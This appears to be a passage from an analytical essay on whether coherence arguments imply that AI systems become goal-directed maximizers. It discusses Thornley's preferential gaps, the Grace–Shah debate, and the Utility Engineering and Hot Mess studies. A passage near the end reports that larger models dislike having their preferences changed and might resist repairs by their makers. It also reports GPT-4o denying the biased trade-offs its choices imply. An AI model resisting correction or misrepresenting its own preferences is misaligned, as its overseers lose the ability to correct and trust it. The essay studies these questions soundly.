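Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. But they might still prefer neither, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because the function would have to give the egg and the album equal numbers. The egg with a dollar would then get a higher number than the album, even though the person doesn't prefer it.

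An agent with this gap looks easy to exploit. It has the egg but doesn't prefer it to the album, so it might trade the egg for the album. A trader then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. The agent doesn't prefer the album to having the egg and a dollar less, so it might accept, which would leave it with its original egg and a dollar less.

Thornley's solution is a rule that once the agent has turned down an option, it never chooses anything it likes less than that option. The agent turned down the egg, so it won't trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, which it likes less than the egg. Keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades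 it will face, and it can plan backward from the last trade.

John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, had suggested a simpler rule of trading only for something strictly better, which also saves the dollar. But an agent following that rule would refuse to swap the egg for the album, so it would miss out if the trader would then have given it the egg and an extra dollar for the album.

The ball creature may also have a gap in its preferences. It prefers fifteen blue balls to ten, but has no preference between a red ball and either amount. If it follows Thornley's rule, then after trading fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will not trade the red one for ten. The trader makes no profit, and the creature never has to settle on a price of twelve.

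The main reply comes from Johan Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires complete preferences. In his comments on Thornley's post, he objected that at the second choice the agent has no reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar, because the original egg is no longer available and it should not matter that the agent could have kept it. He added that wanting to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify Thornley's rule, because an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences.

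Thornley answered that Gustafsson's objections concern what rationality requires, whereas the question about AI is what advanced systems will do. An agent might follow the rule at the second choice even if it has no good reason to. He seems right, and the point also applies to Grace's argument, because the pressure she describes comes from losses and an agent that follows the rule no longer incurs them.

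Gustafsson's second objection still applies, since an agent under this pressure could either complete its preferences or follow Thornley's rule. Completing its preferences might take a lot of work if it has to compare a very large number of things. One commenter on Thornley's post reported that people give inconsistent answers when asked to score options, and thought consistent scores were often not worth the effort. Thornley's rule takes some work too, because the agent must remember what it has turned down.

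Another commenter, Shiney, wondered whether the rule makes an agent's preferences complete after all, because an agent that has given up the egg for the album then acts as if it prefers the album to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley agreed that the rule can have this effect, but only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

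Shah objected to Thornley's title and thought critics had already made the point about completeness, but the two agreed on the mathematics. If an agent has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies, it must be representable as maximizing expected utility. This doesn't follow if its preferences are incomplete.

This weakens the older argument more than Grace's. Her argument only needs reform to make agents more goal-directed, and an agent can stop wasting resources without having a utility function. A ball creature that follows Thornley's rule keeps the blue balls it used to lose and can trade them for whatever it wants, even though it has no fixed view of how many blue balls a red ball is worth.

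## Whether the pressure reaches trained AI systems, and how strong it is

The ball trader wants balls from the start, and Assistant-Bot wants its user to have a gym membership and money. An AI system might not want anything, in which case it would have no preferences to repair. Shah explained in a comment on Grace's post that he had this possibility in mind when he disputed the step from being intelligent to caring about anything at all.

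Shah used to hear people argue fairly often that a superintelligent agent would be rational and would therefore kill everyone. They never showed that the agent wanted anything.

On balance, Shah expected that a superintelligent system would care about things, but he thought this depended on how people built the system. An expert system, a program that applies a large store of rules, might become superintelligent without caring about anything. He also thought it questionable at best whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could be said to care. Another commenter, Htarlov, later suggested that GPT-3 cares in a broad sense about following its prompt. That sense may be too broad to be useful, since it would also imply that a pocket calculator cares about sums.

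### Weak goals and strong goals

Grace replied by distinguishing weakly having goals, which takes only an occasional drive toward something, from strongly having goals, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She had thought coherence arguments were about getting from weakly having goals to strongly having them, so when Shah said they didn't imply goal-directed behavior, she thought he was denying that they supported this step. She asked whether he doubted only that superintelligent machines would weakly have goals in the first place, and he answered, "Yes, that's basically right."

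They also agreed that they didn't know how goal-directed a system must be before the pressure on it becomes strong. Grace pictured a range of systems, from those with no goal-directedness to those with a great deal, and a force pulling systems toward the high end. The force probably doesn't exist at the very bottom. It might become substantial as soon as a system has any goals, in which case a system with a few faint leanings could end up strongly goal-directed without anyone intending it. Or it might stay weak until a system is already close to a perfect maximizer. It would then mostly act on systems that people had already made strongly goal-directed, and it would add little to the danger.

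Two weeks later, the AI Impacts page said the pressure might act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Current systems may not meet the page's conditions for self-reform. Suppose Assistant-Bot runs on an ordinary language model. When it pays $6 for evenings only, the user bears the loss. Even if it notices the mistake, it can't alter its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. It could write itself a note to compare the final deal with the first one, but that would work only while it kept reading the note. A system that helped train its successor would come closer to being able to change its own preferences.

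### A house-tidier made of reflexes

In her 2022 list of counterarguments, Grace described a machine that might face no coherence pressure because it only follows a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Its designers chose the rules so that following them tidies an ordinary house. The machine never searches for ways to make the house tidier, so it won't discover strange new ones, and it may fail in a house unlike those it was designed for. Grace saw "zero pressure" for it to become more coherent, unless some of its rules happened to make it change itself.

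She called such systems weak pseudo-agents. A pseudo-agent pushes toward a goal without being a utility maximizer, and a weak one acts less like a maximizer than humans do. Perfect maximization takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so humans are "pseudo-agents, at best" too. Grace guessed that machine learning at the time produced systems more like the house-tidier than a maximizer, though she added that those systems were not the concern.

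The tidier is under "zero pressure" to reform itself, but its makers could still have a reason to change it. Suppose one rule sends it from the hallway to the kitchen whenever it sees a cup, and another sends it from the kitchen to the hallway whenever it sees a shoe. With a cup in the hallway and a shoe in the kitchen, it might walk back and forth all day. Its makers would notice the untidied house and rewrite a rule. The tidier would then be better at its job, and more goal-directed in the sense that it produced a tidy house more reliably. But it still wouldn't tend to look for new ways of tidying or to gather resources, so its makers can improve it without turning it into the kind of agent that people worry about.

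### What training removes

Developers often train modern AI systems with reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it earns a high score, and rarely rewrite the systems' rules by hand. Grace did not develop an argument from reinforcement learning in 2021, but other defenders of coherence arguments have since relied on one. They argue that if the score depends on outcomes, training will remove any tendency for a system to cycle back to where it started.

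Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for leaving a maze, and the reward shrinks by a tenth with every step it takes. The direct route takes five steps, so it earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the robot first walks around a three-step loop, it earns 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Training will favor the direct route even if the robot never detects the loop. This account of the pressure avoids Ngo's objection because no one has to say what the robot's preferences are.

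But the robot stops circling because its trainers reward it for reaching the exit. If they gave it a point for every lap, it would learn to circle forever, and this would be coherent for a system with a preference over histories. Training therefore supplies a premise that coherence arguments lack, that outcomes matter to the system. With that premise, the rest of the argument is much easier to accept. The premise may well hold for most advanced AI, because companies want results and train for them. But it depends on what people choose to reward, and Shah had said all along that the case for goal-directed AI would need a fact of that kind.

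Training also has limited reach. If the robot would walk in circles only in a kind of maze it never encountered in training, then training didn't penalize this behavior, so the habit may survive. Training will have made the robot more coherent in the mazes it trained on, and perhaps in similar ones. How far the improvement spreads is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't follow from the theorems.

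### Rivals, customers and long jobs

Competition can also remove incoherence, since a coherent agent can take resources from an incoherent one. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the loss. If two trading systems are equally good except that one loses 2% of its capital each year through inconsistent prices, that one will have about half as much as its rival after 35 years. But competition rewards overall performance, and an inconsistent agent can still perform well. If the same system also forecasts well enough to earn 3% a year more than its rival before those losses, it will pull slightly ahead instead.

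Customers may also not want a maximizer. People want AI systems with goals because they can give such a system an objective and let it decide what to do. Grace pointed out that a weak pseudo-agent does this to some extent. A maximizer would do it better, but if slightly wrong goals make maximizers destructive, as the usual argument for AI risk holds, maximizers will also cause smaller problems for their users. She expected the market to settle on systems that achieve much of what users want without side effects bad enough to deter them. As minor evidence, she noted that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. Such a market could still favor more agency than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on people other than the users.

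Long jobs, however, do push AI systems toward goal-directed behavior. A system that spends days rebuilding a company's software needs its thousandth action to serve the same end as its first. Any process that can do this will look a lot like an agent with the job as its goal, and AI companies are competing to build systems that can handle longer jobs. The need to finish long jobs is probably a stronger pressure than the threat of money pumps, because a system that keeps undoing its own work can't finish them.

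Coherence pressure acts on the process that does a job, and that process may be coherent even if the underlying model is not. One copy of a model could spend a day finding a customer the cheapest gym membership while another copy helped the gym sell its most expensive one. Each copy would pursue its goal consistently, but the model would have no settled preference between cheap and expensive memberships. It would take its goal from whoever gave the instructions. To pursue an aim of its own against its users' wishes, an AI would need some preference that lasted from one job to the next. Long jobs might produce such preferences, since habits that help with one job could carry over to others, but being able to finish a long job doesn't prove that a model has them.

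### Parrots, paintings and lotteries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested coherence in roughly the decision theorist's sense. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and required them to choose one from each pair by answering A or B. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers asked in both orders and combined the results to get the probability that a model would prefer one outcome to the other.

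They then tried to explain each model's choices with a utility function. Each outcome *x* got an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some wavering. The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property rights 0, and each a variance of one half, the model should choose the parrot Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time. The larger the language model, the better such functions predicted its choices.

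A good fit could still hide some circular preferences, so Mazeika and colleagues also looked for them directly. They sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, or the reverse. A model that answered at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The rate was below 1% for the largest models. That is low, but 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 1% would leave about 200,000 circles. Many of these may involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, and a trader could earn very little from those.

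Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value they assigned to its outcomes, as expected utility requires. The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive the models were, and took growing decisiveness as a sign of increasingly complete preferences. But indifference is compatible with complete preferences, and a test that allows only A or B can't distinguish it from Thornley's preferential gaps. They could have tested for the difference by adding a dollar to one option, as in the example of the egg and the wedding album.

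Two other tests came closer to measuring goal-directedness. In one, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points that could lead to either of two endings. An agent that cares about endings should value each starting point according to how likely it is to lead to the good ending, for example 70% for one and 20% for the other. Larger models did this better, and the effect disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. In the other test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. In a substantial minority of answers, they didn't follow their own ranking, although doing so only required writing a sentence.

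One finding looks like the kind of internal conflict Grace had in mind. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues say the same model may deny favoring one country's people if someone asks it directly. If so, its preferences are consistent within one type of question but conflict with its answers to another. This conflict could persist indefinitely, since the model loses nothing from it.

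The study shows that larger models have more coherent stated preferences, but it does not show that coherence pressure caused this, because it compared different models and did not follow any one model as it changed. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' preferences resemble one another more, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. That text may also explain the coherence. A model that gets better at predicting what people write may pick up a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes without ever losing anything by being inconsistent.

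When Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would flip, larger models tended to dislike the flip more if the preference was strong. A model that acted on this dislike would prefer small repairs to its values over drastic ones, which fits Grace's guess that agents that reform themselves resemble their old selves. It might also resist repairs by its makers. The researchers say their results don't show that current models actively resist having their values changed.

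### A hot mess

A study from the following year seems to point in the opposite direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

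For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests the model's code passed and measured error as the average squared distance from passing them all.

| Program's results | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the first test and fails the second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes one test each time, either one equally often | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
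| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The last program is by far the best, and it also has the highest error-incoherence, because a program can become more incoherent on this measure just by getting better. If a program passes every test with the same probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*.

That arithmetic doesn't explain the study's main result, which is that variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which newer models have since overtaken, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the result, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half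 and a shorter half. The longer half was about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence.

Model size had a mixed effect on coherence. On a test of general knowledge, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

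Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics quickly objected. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, complained that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A commenter on RobertM's post saw little or no connection between the paper's measure and incoherent reasoning. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

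The complaint about the word is right, at least for Grace's argument. The fruit trader's victim has circular preferences, but it makes the same three bad swaps every time, so its errors have no variance and its error-incoherence is zero. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could have high error-incoherence if it was indifferent between several wrong answers and picked among them at random. Larger models can therefore have more consistent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues found, and still make less consistent mistakes on hard problems.

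The study is more relevant to whether coherent preferences would lead to effective action. Hägele and colleagues argue that only an extremely small share of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimizing any fixed goal, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to become optimizers without considerable effort. That is a fair reason not to assume that optimizers appear by default. But training is a considerable effort, and engineers build chess-playing machines because they want them, even though only a tiny share of possible machines can play chess.

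When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again. Mazeika and colleagues also intervened from outside, rewriting a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. No model in either study found and repaired a conflict among its own preferences, which is the case Grace's argument was mainly about.
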